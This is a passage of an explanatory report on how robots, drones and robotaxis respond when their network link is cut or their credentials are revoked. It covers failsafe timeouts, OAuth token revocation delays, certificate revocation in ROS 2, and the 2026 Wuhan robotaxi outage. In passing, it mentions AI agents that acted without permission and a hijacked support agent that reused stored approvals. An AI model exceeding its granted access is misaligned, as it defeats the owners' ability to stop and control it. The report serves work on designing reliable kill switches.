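The robot might also lose a safety function. Parada says that ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. If ER 2 runs on a server, cutting the link removes that check while the arms keep moving. The robot also can no longer ask a person for help when it is uncertain, another ability that Google tests in the planner. These losses would matter little if a light curtain or an onboard sensor independently stopped the robot when someone came too close, as one should on a robot that works near people.

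Setting a watchdog is harder for a remote planner than for a remote action model. An action server sends something several times a second, so half a second of silence indicates a problem. A planner may have nothing to send for twenty seconds while the robot crosses a room. A short time limit on its instructions would stop the robot constantly, and a long one would be of little use in an emergency. At 1 m/s, a robot would reach a shelf 8 m away well before a 20-second limit expired. Designers can solve this by having the server send a small "still connected" message several times a second, even when it has no new instruction. This makes the half-second watchdog and the 0.75 m stop possible again.

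Each instruction can also carry an expiry time, like the short-lived commands that Boston Dynamics recommends for Spot. This limits how long the robot can follow an old plan, even if the connection works but the planner has stalled. In Figure's Helix, half a second without a new goal would mean about four missed updates.

### When everything runs on the robot

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* advertises the model for robots that have to work without network delay or an internet connection. The model runs entirely on the robot's own hardware and turns images, text and past actions into new actions. As of mid-2026, only selected testers had access to it. Parada announced the first on-device version in June 2025 and also presented its independence from a data network as an advantage. That version needed 250 milliseconds to get from perception to action, according to The Decoder's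 *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*.

Cutting the network may have no effect on a robot like this. Its model keeps receiving images and issuing commands, and unless the designers added a watchdog on the link, the robot finishes its task and may start the next one in its queue. No row in the table above applies, because losing the connection does not make the robot brake.

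Most owners would want this behaviour during an ordinary outage, because a robot that can still see and balance is less of a hazard than one that freezes in a doorway whenever the wireless signal dips. But the same independence makes a network cut useless as a kill switch. I don't see a way around this unless the robot can tell an outage from a deliberate disconnection, and the link goes silent in both cases.

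An operator who cuts the link can no longer send a stop command over it. If the robot's model runs onboard, it makes sense to send the stop command first, wait for the robot to confirm it, and then disconnect.

A robot's model can run on board or on a remote server, and you can't tell which from the model's name. According to Modal, Physical Intelligence normally downloads its models to graphics processors attached to each robot, but uses remote servers for robots without them and for experiments with models too large to fit on board. If the network link were cut, one robot could therefore run out of commands within a second while another, doing the same task with the same company's model, carried on.

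### When the provider refuses

A model's provider can also cut off a robot by refusing its requests, even while the network link works. The robot then gets no new actions or plans. The provider may be a different company from the robot's owner, as when a developer uses ER 2 through Google, and it may not know what the robot is holding at the time.

If the server sends a refusal instead of going silent, the client can respond without waiting for a timeout. Suppose the client requests a chunk of actions every half second and treats a refusal as a command to stop. The robot then starts to brake at most about half a second after the provider's decision, plus the time for one exchange with the server. If the programmer made the client retry after every error, the refusal makes no difference, and the robot plays out its chunk as if the cable had been cut.

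A model that runs on the robot doesn't send requests to the provider's API, so the provider can't stop the robot's next movement by cutting API access. The provider can still refuse future updates.

### What drones do

Drone pilots lose radio contact often enough that the makers of autopilots have written down what should happen next. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists the possible responses in order of severity. Apart from ignoring the loss or sending a warning, they are:

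| Response | What the drone does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A multirotor hovers; a fixed-wing aircraft circles | Uses up the battery |
| Return | Flies back to its home position | Needs to know where it is and where home is |
| Land | Comes down where it is | Something may be underneath |
| Disarm | Stops the motors at once | A multirotor falls |
| Terminate | Shuts off all controllers and moves the outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute | Ends controlled flight |

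When a drone loses the signal from its pilot's remote control, it keeps flying as though the sticks were still in their last position until a timeout expires. PX4's documentation therefore recommends keeping the timeout short. COEX's *Failsafe configuration*, a guide for a drone kit, recommends 0.5 seconds, the same as the watchdog in the example above. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 5 m in that time. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 10 m to stop.

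By default, most PX4 failsafes first make the drone hold for a set period, which gives the pilot time to notice and intervene before it does anything more drastic. Users can lengthen this pause for long flights, where the signal may come and go. If contact returns during the pause, the pilot has to switch flight modes to regain control. Moving the sticks isn't enough, so an accidental nudge can't cancel the failsafe.

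PX4 has a separate timeout and response for losing the pilot's remote control, the data link to a ground station, and the connection to an outside computer that sends flight commands. Losing the outside computer is the closest match to a robot losing the server that sends its actions. When that connection fails, the drone waits for a set delay and then switches to a flight mode the user chose in advance. If several failsafes trigger together, PX4 applies the most severe response. For example, a drone set to return when it loses the remote control and to land when it loses the ground station will land if it loses both.

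The event that breaks the link may also disable what the fallback depends on. Jamming, for instance, can block satellite navigation along with the radio. When PX4 has lost both manual control and a reliable position, it first tries to return, then to land, and if it has no position estimate at all, it descends. A walking robot needs a similar sequence of fallbacks, because it can't walk back to its charger if it has lost its cameras.

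Users can also tell PX4 to ignore a lost link in particular flight modes. A drone on a preprogrammed route may then fly the whole route without contact, like a robot with an onboard model. There can be good reasons for this setting. *Telemetry Loss While Flying in Autonomous Mode*, a post on the PX4 forum, describes how a home-built 7.5 kg aeroplane lost its ground link in mid-mission. The autopilot switched to hold, cut the throttle to zero and banked, and the heavy aircraft stalled and crashed. The owner proposed disabling the response so that the plane would continue its mission next time. This is one person's unverified account, but the diagnosis is plausible, and it shows that switching to hold is safe only if the aircraft can keep flying in that mode.

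The owner in that case could choose the response, but other manufacturers offer less choice. Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* lists the response to a lost data link as a read-only setting, fixed at return. In a later Skydio list for the X10D drone, the user can change the setting, but only between return, still the default, and no response. A company that sells finished drones can test one fallback thoroughly on a known airframe. PX4 has to work on aircraft its developers have never seen, so whoever configures the aircraft has to know which response suits it.

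ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes a failsafe for another open-source autopilot that also covers links inside the aircraft. The failsafe can respond to five kinds of event, including loss of contact with the ground station. Once a user enables its termination system, a second, smaller processor also monitors the main one and terminates the flight if communication between them fails, for example because the flight software has crashed. Termination is irreversible. The smaller processor does the same job as a safety controller in a robot, and it works even when the radio link and the main computer have both failed.

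PX4's kill switch doesn't work once the drone has lost the remote control signal, because the command travels by radio. When the signal is available, flipping the switch on the remote control immediately stops all the motors, and the pilot has five seconds to reverse this before the drone disarms itself. After the signal is lost, only the failsafe chosen before takeoff can stop the drone.

### Two humanoid failures in 2026

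The robot that thrashed at the World Robot Conference may have lost contact with its remote control, but the evidence is thin. NDTV reproduces a social media post of 20 August which says that the remote "reportedly died". Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) also says "reportedly", while Abdulrahman (2026), in *Robot Runs Wild After Remote Failure At Beijing World Robot Conference*, states the lost connection as fact but gives no source. *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, also says that the remote had stopped working. It distinguishes this robot from another at the same event that ran too fast, hit a barrier and fell backwards, giving off sparks.

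Other accounts do not mention a lost link. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) relies on a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest, which used a visitor's footage. *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that lists the cause only as "technical failures". None of these reports names the manufacturer or quotes an engineer, so the number of outlets that mention the remote adds little support to the original claim.

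Several causes could explain the movements. A walking controller that kept running after the robot fell would keep swinging the legs with no floor under them. A faulty tilt sensor or a failed attempt to stand up could produce similar movements. The robot may also have fallen before it lost its connection, or it may never have lost it.

The footage shows how people responded more clearly than it shows what caused the incident. According to NDTV, the engineers seemed unable to power the robot down quickly. The reports don't say whether it had an emergency-stop button. If it did, nobody managed to use it promptly. If the only stop control was on the remote and the remote stopped working, the staff would have had little choice but to grab a machine with powerful moving limbs.

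At the Computex trade fair in Taipei earlier that summer, a communication fault reportedly had the opposite effect and made a humanoid robot collapse on stage. The robot, built by Qualcomm's partner Neura Robotics, had carried out a tray holding a computer for robots that the chip company was presenting. It collapsed beside the presenter a few seconds after he resumed his speech. TechSpot (2026) identifies the robot as the 4NE1 Gen 3.5, which is 5 feet 9 inches tall.

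The video spread only in late July. On 28 July, Yangcheng Evening News' *高通机器人演示时突然“瘫倒”，被盖上黑布抬走* (2026) reported that Qualcomm had not yet given a technical explanation. Three days later, the company sent one to Tom's Hardware, which published *Qualcomm-powered robot collapses spectacularly on stage during company's keynote* (2026). Qualcomm said that "a brief communication glitch" had triggered a fault in the prototype and started a controlled shutdown. According to the company, the robot then performed a designed "safe-collapse", lowering itself to its knees to protect its surroundings, and the safety systems worked as intended.

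The descriptions of the video only partly fit this. Yangcheng Evening News says that the robot's knees bent and the tray fell before the robot came to rest in an odd position, so it may well have begun to kneel. But Tom's Hardware describes a sudden, noisy collapse that ended in a backbend, after which one hand rose briefly, and TechSpot also says the robot folded backwards. If it ended up bent backwards, it did not simply lower itself to its knees. Perhaps the designed sequence started and then failed, or perhaps the design removes most of the motor torque and leaves the robot in whatever pose results. Qualcomm has not published the logs that would show which happened.

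Even if the robot responded as planned, the response didn't suit the situation, because the presenter had just taken the hardware off its tray and was still standing next to it. Under the protective zone that Prather and Keller sketch, with a radius equal to the robot's height, he should have been at least 1.75 m away. He got clear by spinning to the side. If a robot may drop to the floor when a connection fails, people need to keep that distance all the time, because a communication fault gives no warning.

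Qualcomm's statement also does not specify which connection failed. It could have been a wireless link to an operator. But the hardware on show was meant to run AI on the robot itself, and a break between the onboard computer and the joints would also count as a communication fault. That would resemble the failure that ArduPilot's second processor guards against, and the collapse would then be poor evidence of what happens when someone cuts a humanoid's internet connection.

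## What happens when a credential is revoked while the machine is working?

Providers usually shut out a robot by revoking its credential. The issuer marks the credential invalid on its own computers, which may be far from the robot and the services it uses, and the change spreads to the issuer's other servers. Each service that accepts the credential then either receives the update or keeps using a stored result from an earlier check. Even after the update arrives, a connection the robot has already opened with the credential may stay open, because some services check credentials only when a connection begins.

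Once a service refuses the robot, the robot behaves as it would after losing that service for any other reason. The time revocation takes therefore adds to the delays calculated in the previous section, and it is often much longer than those delays.

### How a service checks a token

Many online services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program send an access token with each request instead of a password. The program may also hold a refresh token, which usually lasts longer and is used only to get new access tokens.

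*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs for access tokens. A token can be a reference number that the service has to check with the issuer on every request, so the next request fails once the issuer has revoked it. Or a token can be self-contained, carrying the permission and the issuer's digital signature, so the service can approve a request without contacting anyone.

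Self-contained tokens are quick to check but hard to revoke. The signature proves that the issuer made a statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the issuer still stands by it (API Evangelist, 2026). A service that checks only the signature and the token's contents will accept the token until it expires, even if the owner has since declared the device compromised. To refuse it sooner, the service needs more recent information, such as a list of revoked tokens.

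A common compromise is to issue self-contained tokens that expire quickly. The issuer can't revoke the current token but can refuse to renew it.

Revoking a certificate may not end an open connection, because a service often checks the certificate when the connection opens and then relies on the encrypted channel. The connection that Modal and Physical Intelligence built for robots stays open to avoid delays. If a service like this checked the robot's credential only at the start, it would keep sending actions after the revocation until someone closed the channel.

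| How the service checks | When a revocation takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a self-contained token | When the token expires | The robot keeps its authority until then |
| Asks the issuer at every request | At the next request, once the issuer's servers agree | An outage at the issuer can affect every robot at once |
| Asks the issuer and stores the answer | When the stored answer expires | The answer may be out of date |
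| Checks a certificate when the connection opens | When the connection closes | A long session can outlive the certificate |

Stored approvals are a security risk for software agents too. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is the New Zealand edition of guidance that six cyber-security agencies from five countries published on 1 May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's edition describes a customer-support agent whose owner grants it broad access at start-up, including to another company's scheduling tool. An attacker takes over the tool, and the agent keeps using its stored approvals to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The agencies recommend verifying identity and permission at every request.

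Their guidance covers language-model agents in ordinary IT systems, and they advise using them only for low-risk tasks. The control rates described earlier limit how a robot can follow this guidance. Checking with a server takes 10 to 15 milliseconds on a good link like Modal's, which is fast enough for a robot that requests a chunk of actions twice a second. A controller that sets joint targets 200 times a second has only 5 milliseconds for each, so the answer would arrive two or three targets late. In practice, the check has to happen when the robot requests a chunk or a task.

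### Revoking the right token

A robot can still have access after an operator successfully revokes a token. The OAuth specification requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that without support for revoking access tokens, revoking the refresh token leaves the current access token working.

The opposite mistake is to revoke only the access token. The specification allows the issuer to revoke the matching refresh token as well, but does not require it. If the refresh token survives, the robot's program can use it to request a new access token when the old one is refused, and may be back at work within a second. An emergency procedure should therefore revoke the refresh token and everything issued with it.

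A success code from the issuer is poor evidence that the revocation worked. The issuer returns the same code if the token was already invalid, so an operator who pastes in the wrong string may also see a success message. Even after the issuer revokes the right token, some of its servers may not have received the update yet.

This procedure was designed for a cooperative program that cancels its own token, for instance when a user logs out. An operator trying to stop a hijacked robot, however, needs to cancel tokens that the robot holds. Issuers can do this on their own initiative, but the specification doesn't define a way for an outside party to request it. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), an individual draft that is not yet a standard, proposes a request that would let a security tool ask an issuer to cancel all of a user's existing tokens.

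Okta, an identity management company, uses the term "kill switch" for a manual procedure in its product for AI agents. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. Once all three are disabled, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but tokens it already holds remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Other agents that get their tokens from the same server presumably can't renew them either.

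According to Okta, neither a policy violation nor unusual behaviour triggers this procedure automatically, so customers who need a fast response have to set up monitoring alerts and write instructions for the person on duty. Automatic triggers are planned, but for now the time to stop an agent includes the time someone takes to read the alert and work through the screens. If that takes two minutes, a robot moving at 1 m/s can travel 120 m before anyone revokes its credential.

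### How long the change takes to spread

Large cloud providers keep copies of their access records on many servers, and a change takes time to reach all of them. AWS warns customers that permission changes are not immediately visible everywhere. The length of this delay matters a good deal for a kill switch, and at least one measurement of it has been published.

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon reports creating a Google API key, deleting it, and then sending three to five requests per second until none had succeeded for several minutes. He ran this test ten times over two days. The deleted keys kept working for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of around 16, although Google says in its console that a deleted key can no longer make requests. Ten trials is a small sample, and Leon works for Aikido, which sells security products, but he describes the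 method fully enough for others to repeat it. Google closed his report as "won't fix". Leon understands Google's position to be that the delay is a known property of the system, not a security flaw.

Deleted keys also worked more often in some trials and regions than in others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. In another test, run from virtual machines in three regions, the median success rate over the whole window was about 49% from the eastern United States and western Europe, and 22% from Southeast Asia.

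For a robot, this unevenness may matter more than the 23 minutes. Suppose its server accepts half of all requests after a revocation, and the robot asks for a chunk of actions every half second. If its program retries after each refusal, the robot carries on in fits and starts until the last server has caught up. If the program treats any refusal as an order to stop, the expected number of requests up to and including the first refusal is

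1/(1 − p)

where p is the share of requests that succeed. With p at 0.5, the robot gets its first refusal after two requests on average, or about a second. Even at 79% it would take fewer than five requests, or about 2.4 seconds. A few lines of code on the robot could thus shorten a delay of many minutes to a few seconds.

The calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of reaching an up-to-date server, but a robot with a single long connection might keep reaching the same outdated server for the whole window. A program that stops at the first refusal will also stop for temporary errors, unless the service distinguishes a revoked credential from an overloaded server.

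Google can revoke other credentials much faster. Leon found that deleting one of the newer keys for its Gemini models took effect in about a minute, and deleting a service account key (a credential for programs rather than people) in about 5 seconds. He also cites another researcher's finding of a 4-second delay for deleted AWS keys. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives estimates for permission changes. The table converts these delays into distance for the robot moving at 1 m/s.

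| Change | Time to take effect | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an AWS access key | About 4 s | 4 m |
| Delete a Google service account key | About 5 s | 5 m |
| Delete a newer Gemini API key | About 1 min | 60 m |
| Change a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 min, possibly 7 or longer | 120 to 420 m or more |
| Delete an older Google API key | About 8 to 23 min | About 480 to 1,380 m |
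| Remove a member from a Google group | Typically several minutes, possibly hours | 3.6 km for each hour |

The distances are more useful as a measure of how much more work a robot could do, since no warehouse robot would travel a kilometre in a straight line. In the median time of 16 minutes, a robot fetching boxes from a shelf 50 m away could make nine more round trips, ignoring loading time.

Removing a robot from a group is an especially bad way to stop it. Google Cloud says that removing a member is generally slower to take effect than adding one, and that changes to groups within groups take longer still. An administrator who manages a fleet through nested groups might find that a misbehaving robot keeps its access for hours after it is removed, even though new robots gain access quickly.

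### Token lifetime and stopping distance

Now suppose the issuer's servers all agree instantly, but the service accepts a self-contained token that lasts five minutes. If the operator revokes the robot's access just after the robot has renewed its token, the robot can travel

d = v·L = 1 m/s × 300 s = 300 m

where v is its speed and L the token's lifetime. If the revocation is equally likely to come at any moment in the token's life, the average is 150 m. Either figure makes the 0.35 m that the robot needs to brake irrelevant.

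Slow propagation makes this worse, because the robot may ask for its next token from a server that has not heard of the revocation, and receive another full five minutes. If the change takes a time P to reach every server, the robot can travel up to

d = v·(P + L)

Google gives two minutes as typical for a policy change, which brings this to 420 m. The same formula applies to a service that asks the issuer and stores the answer, where L is how long it keeps the answer.

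Shorter-lived tokens reduce how far a robot can travel after its credential is revoked, but they leave it more exposed to ordinary outages. A robot has to renew its token before it expires, and might do so halfway through the token's lifetime. If an outage begins just before the renewal, the robot then has only half the token's lifetime left. A five-minute token would therefore keep it authorized through any outage shorter than two and a half minutes. A ten-second token would cut the worst-case travel to 10 m, but the robot could lose its authority in any outage longer than five seconds.

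The point a fleet operator should choose on this scale depends on what else can stop the robot. If an emergency stop and an onboard person detector work independently of the token, five minutes may be acceptable, since the token only has to keep a dismissed robot from starting more work. If the token is the only remote control, even ten seconds is far too long to protect someone in the robot's way.

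### Cutting the link instead of waiting

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission. The advice also covers credentials, and following it would make revocation more precise. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of people and other systems, with only the permissions its task requires and credentials that have the shortest viable lifetime. If ten robots share one key, an operator can't cut off the one that is misbehaving without cutting off the other nine, even if they are carrying loads.

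The agency counts authenticated sessions, as well as keys and OAuth grants, in an agent's "blast radius", the extent of the damage it could do. This makes sense because a session can outlast the credential that opened it, so an inventory of keys alone would miss connections that are still open.

Turner also reports a suggestion that could avoid much of the delay. A proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service, can add the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. The owner can then end the agent's access by stopping the proxy, without waiting for a token to expire or for the revocation to reach all of a provider's servers. This works only if the agent has no other route to the service and no other credential, which is one reason the agency advises denying network connections by default.

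In an emergency, the NCSC advises cutting an agent's links to the network and to its model, which avoids the delay in revoking credentials. A block at the owner's firewall can take effect on a software agent while its revoked token still works, but the same cut may have no effect on a robot that runs its model on board. The advice is for organisations running autonomous agents on computers, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

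Cutting a robot's network access can also prevent a revocation from taking effect. Some robots check the credentials of whoever sends them commands, and they need a network connection to check whether the issuer has revoked those credentials. Suppose an attacker has stolen an operator's tablet and controls a robot over a local radio link. If the owner cuts the robot's internet connection first, the robot won't receive notice that the tablet's certificate is invalid and will keep accepting its commands. As with a stop command, the owner should if possible wait for the robot to confirm the revocation before cutting the internet connection.

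### Certificates inside the robot

Robots also use credentials between their own programs. ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for building robots, divides the software into parts that exchange messages, such as a camera program, a route planner and a motor controller. These messages often travel through DDS (Data Distribution Service), a communication standard from the Object Management Group. The DDS Security extension gives each participant a certificate, so that an unknown program on the network can't simply pose as the route planner.

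eProsima's *Authentication plugin* describes how Fast DDS, one implementation of the standard, handles this. When two participants meet, each checks the other's certificate against a certificate authority that both trust. If the check fails, the software rejects the other participant. If it succeeds, the two establish a shared secret, which they can use to encrypt later messages. A certificate that becomes invalid an hour afterwards doesn't change that secret, so the conversation can continue unless another mechanism looks at the certificate again.

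Whether such a mechanism exists has depended on the product and its version. An older manual from RTI, another supplier of DDS, listed revocation of identities and permissions as unsupported. The manual for RTI's newer software has sections on dynamically revoking the certificates of both local and remote participants, renewing certificates and checking their status online. For ROS 2, victomteng1997 (2021) reported in *Security vulnerabilities due to the lack of revocation and validation processes* that its security tools, SROS2, had no process for revoking certificates and that a robot could keep using expired permission files. This was one user's report, and the user invited corrections.

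OMG's *DDS-SECURITY 1.3b1 RTF* records a change to the standard that adds settings for a list of revoked certificates and for an online service that reports a certificate's status. Each check can be set to AUTO, REQUIRED or IGNORED. The name IGNORED suggests that a system could follow the new version and still disregard revocations.

Revoking certificates on a running machine also relies on code that is seldom used. The RTI release notes for version 7.3.0 list critical bugs in this feature, including one in which the software read invalid memory when someone changed a certificate or revocation list in two ways at the same time. Such errors can crash a program, so a revocation meant to withdraw a robot's permission in an orderly way could suddenly stop the software keeping it upright.

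An owner can test how a particular robot responds by revoking a running program's certificate and checking whether its messages still arrive. If the middleware drops the route planner, the walking controller receives no new destinations and can bring the robot to a standing stop. If it drops the balance controller, the legs behave as if someone had killed that program. If it drops neither, the revocation may take effect only when a program restarts and tries to rejoin, perhaps days later.

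An expired credential can cause the same trouble without anyone revoking it. If the balance controller's certificate expires while the robot is carrying a box, software that strictly enforces the expiry date may make the robot fall. Ignoring the date keeps the robot upright but leaves a security hole.

### When revocation works too quickly

An owner can revoke a robot's access too early as well as too late. If the owner revokes Digit's access after it has lifted its 16 kg box to chest height, and its software requires a valid token for every movement, the service will reject the command to lower the box just as it would reject a command to fetch another. At best, the robot stands still and holds the box until somebody comes or its battery runs out.

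A technician sent to the robot may find that it rejects her commands too. Her tablet might use the same account that the owner has just disabled. Or the owner might have revoked the robot's own certificate, in which case the tablet won't connect to the robot, because in a system like Fast DDS each side checks the other's certificate. Either way, she has only the emergency stop left. If the robot has to get down safely before the power is cut, a safe stop depends on that routine working without a token.

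Lodderstedt and colleagues require every program that uses OAuth to be ready for its token to become invalid at any time. For a website, that means showing a login page, but a robot needs a safe state that it can reach from wherever it is, using only permissions that nobody can revoke remotely.

### Separating the permissions

When a credential has too many uses, the usual remedy is to split it. A working robot could sensibly have separate permissions for starting work, finishing safely and being recovered.

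| Permission | What it allows | Who holds it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work | New tasks, new loads, normal speed | The fleet software, through a short-lived token | Revocation, expiry or loss of contact |
| Finish safely | Setting down a load, stepping clear, kneeling | The robot's own controller, with no remote token | A fixed time limit or an emergency stop |
| Be recovered | Slow movement under a person's direct control, release of the load, power-off | Named operators, through a separately issued credential | The end of the recovery, or revocation on its own |

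When the owner revokes permission to work, the robot immediately loses the permissions in the first row and keeps those in the second for a short time. If the designers allow it ten seconds at no more than 0.2 m/s, it can travel at most 2 m, compared with 300 m with the five-minute token. A wheeled cart on a level floor may not need this extra time, because it can brake. The designers of a walking robot would have to test whether ten seconds is enough from every pose the robot might be in when the revocation arrives.

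If a robot is allowed to finish after its credential is revoked, the rule should define finishing by the state the robot ends in, not by the task. "Finish what you are doing" could mean walking the remaining 30 m to a loading bay and stacking the box. "Put the box down on the nearest clear floor and stand still" is much less open to interpretation.

The owner may have revoked the credential because the robot's software is compromised, and so won't want to give that software ten more seconds of control. This is a good reason to keep the finishing routine out of the main software and to have the safety controller enforce the routine's limits on speed and time. But a separate routine that relies on cameras and balance software can't be fully independent of the rest of the robot. If the owner suspects that those parts are compromised too, cutting the power and letting the robot fall may be the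 better choice, provided nobody is close enough to be hit.

Anyone who steals the recovery credential can move the robot. Designers can limit the damage by accepting it only at low speed and only from someone who is physically at the machine. It must also be possible to check the credential without the internet, because a robot often needs recovering when its connection has failed. The rules for industrial control systems (IEC 62443) and vehicle immobilisers, discussed in a later section, deal with related conflicts between security and safe operation.

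Robots should check credentials less strictly for stop commands than for movement commands. If an operator's certificate expired last night and she sends a stop command this morning, a strict robot ignores her and keeps walking. A lenient robot would obey her, but it would also let a former employee with an old certificate interrupt the work. For a machine that can stop safely, that interruption is usually the less harmful mistake. A drone over a crowd cannot safely cut its motors, so the equivalent command should make it land somewhere clear. The physical emergency stop should need no credential.

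The joint guidance of May 2026 contains the elements of such a scheme, although it was written for software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends separate roles, one of them named "Actuator", with clear boundaries and an expiry for any authority that one agent passes to another. By default, an agent in an uncertain situation should stop and refer the matter to a person. The guidance also asks for graceful degradation, so that a system keeps some of its functions when others fail. These last two recommendations can conflict when a robot is holding up a load, because stopping at once would leave the load in the air, while keeping partial function would let the robot put it down.

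Two more of its recommendations work for robots if the designers choose the right moments. The agencies want credentials to expire when a job is complete. A robot's job should count as complete only when the load is down and the robot is stable, even if the fleet software has already closed the order. The agencies also want agents to obtain credentials just in time for high-impact actions. The best time to check a warehouse robot's permission is just before it grips the box, because a refusal then leaves it standing with empty hands.

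## What have stopped robotaxi fleets shown?

A robot that loses its permissions or its network link needs a safe state it can reach by itself. Driverless taxis have had to reach one in traffic, sometimes a hundred at a time. No report suggests that anyone deliberately sent a stop command in the cases below, so they are poor evidence of how quickly or reliably a kill switch would work. They are better evidence of where cars end up when remote support or normal operation fails, and of what happens to the people in and around them.

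### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

An automated vehicle that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which a crash is unlikely. The term appears in SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Most robotaxis are meant to operate at level 4, so they have to reach this condition without a person's help.

The simplest way to stop is to brake in the lane. The car doesn't need to find a gap or a free space at the roadside, so it can do this even with failing sensors. But the drivers behind it may not expect a stationary car. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, a driver at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 m to stop. If a van hides the stationary car and swerves away when the driver is only 40 m from the car, the driver hits it at about 73 km/h.

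Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but the car has to keep driving for a while despite the fault that triggered the stop. On an elevated road, there may be nowhere to stop out of traffic. Moving the car can also hurt someone, most obviously after a collision. In October 2023, a robotaxi from the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, or about 6 m (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). At 2 m/s, a car covers that distance in three seconds, probably too quickly for a remote assistant to notice and intervene. A car that may have a person underneath it should stay where it is, even in a busy lane.

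In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he has pushed for four years to set a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs at level 3, a lower level of automation. This is a sensible test, because almost any car can stop, but choosing a safe place to stop is hard.

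### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had hundreds of cars in Wuhan. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports of cars blocking the roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March. Early the next morning, the police attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure and said nobody was injured.

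The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a video in which a traffic officer says at least 100 cars stopped. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. The lights and passenger screens still worked, so the cars had not lost all electrical power.

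One passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A message on the screen said that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told help was on its way, and eventually got out. Other passengers, stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, were afraid to open the door.

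Lu Guanggu, who was riding on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The app still showed his trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. His car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. It could still move by then, so it had spent part of the evening in a dangerous place without being physically stuck. The account doesn't establish whether a remote operator helped the car or the original fault had cleared.

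The police reported no injuries, but Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, citing WIRED magazine's reporting, lists at least three crashes. In one, a driver hit a stationary robotaxi after the car in front of him suddenly changed lanes to avoid it, much as in the example above. In another, a van hit the back of a robotaxi. These accounts come largely from social media, so the true number could be higher.

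### An unexplained stop

The cause of the Wuhan stop remains officially unexplained. On 2 April, an official at the city's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, and on 5 September FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not.

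Several accounts nevertheless attribute the stoppage to a lost cloud connection. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with their cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" and stopped them where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the company's computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together.

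Some direct evidence supports this explanation. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue", and FintecDaily cites another passenger who heard much the same from customer service. But statements to passengers are weaker evidence than an engineering finding, and "network" could mean anything from a mobile connection to a crashed server. A faulty update sent to every car could also stop a fleet at once, as could an expired certificate, one of the risks described in the previous section.

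If the cars braked in their lanes because they lost their network connection, someone had chosen that response in advance, and cutting a robotaxi's network access would be a fast but dangerous kill switch. If a bad update disabled the driving software, we can learn little from the event about how robotaxis respond to losing their connection.

The authorities responded before publishing a cause. According to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis in April and asked local governments to review their own safety monitoring. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the government had also stopped issuing new permits, so companies couldn't add cars, start test projects or expand to new cities. Existing fleets outside Wuhan could keep operating, but Baidu's service in the city was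 suspended. Permits gradually resumed after an industry-wide review ended in late June.

In early August, Apollo Go's cars were available again in three Wuhan districts, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes this as a partial restart, away from the busiest central roads. In one of the districts, customers could order a car but waited a long time without getting one.

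### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

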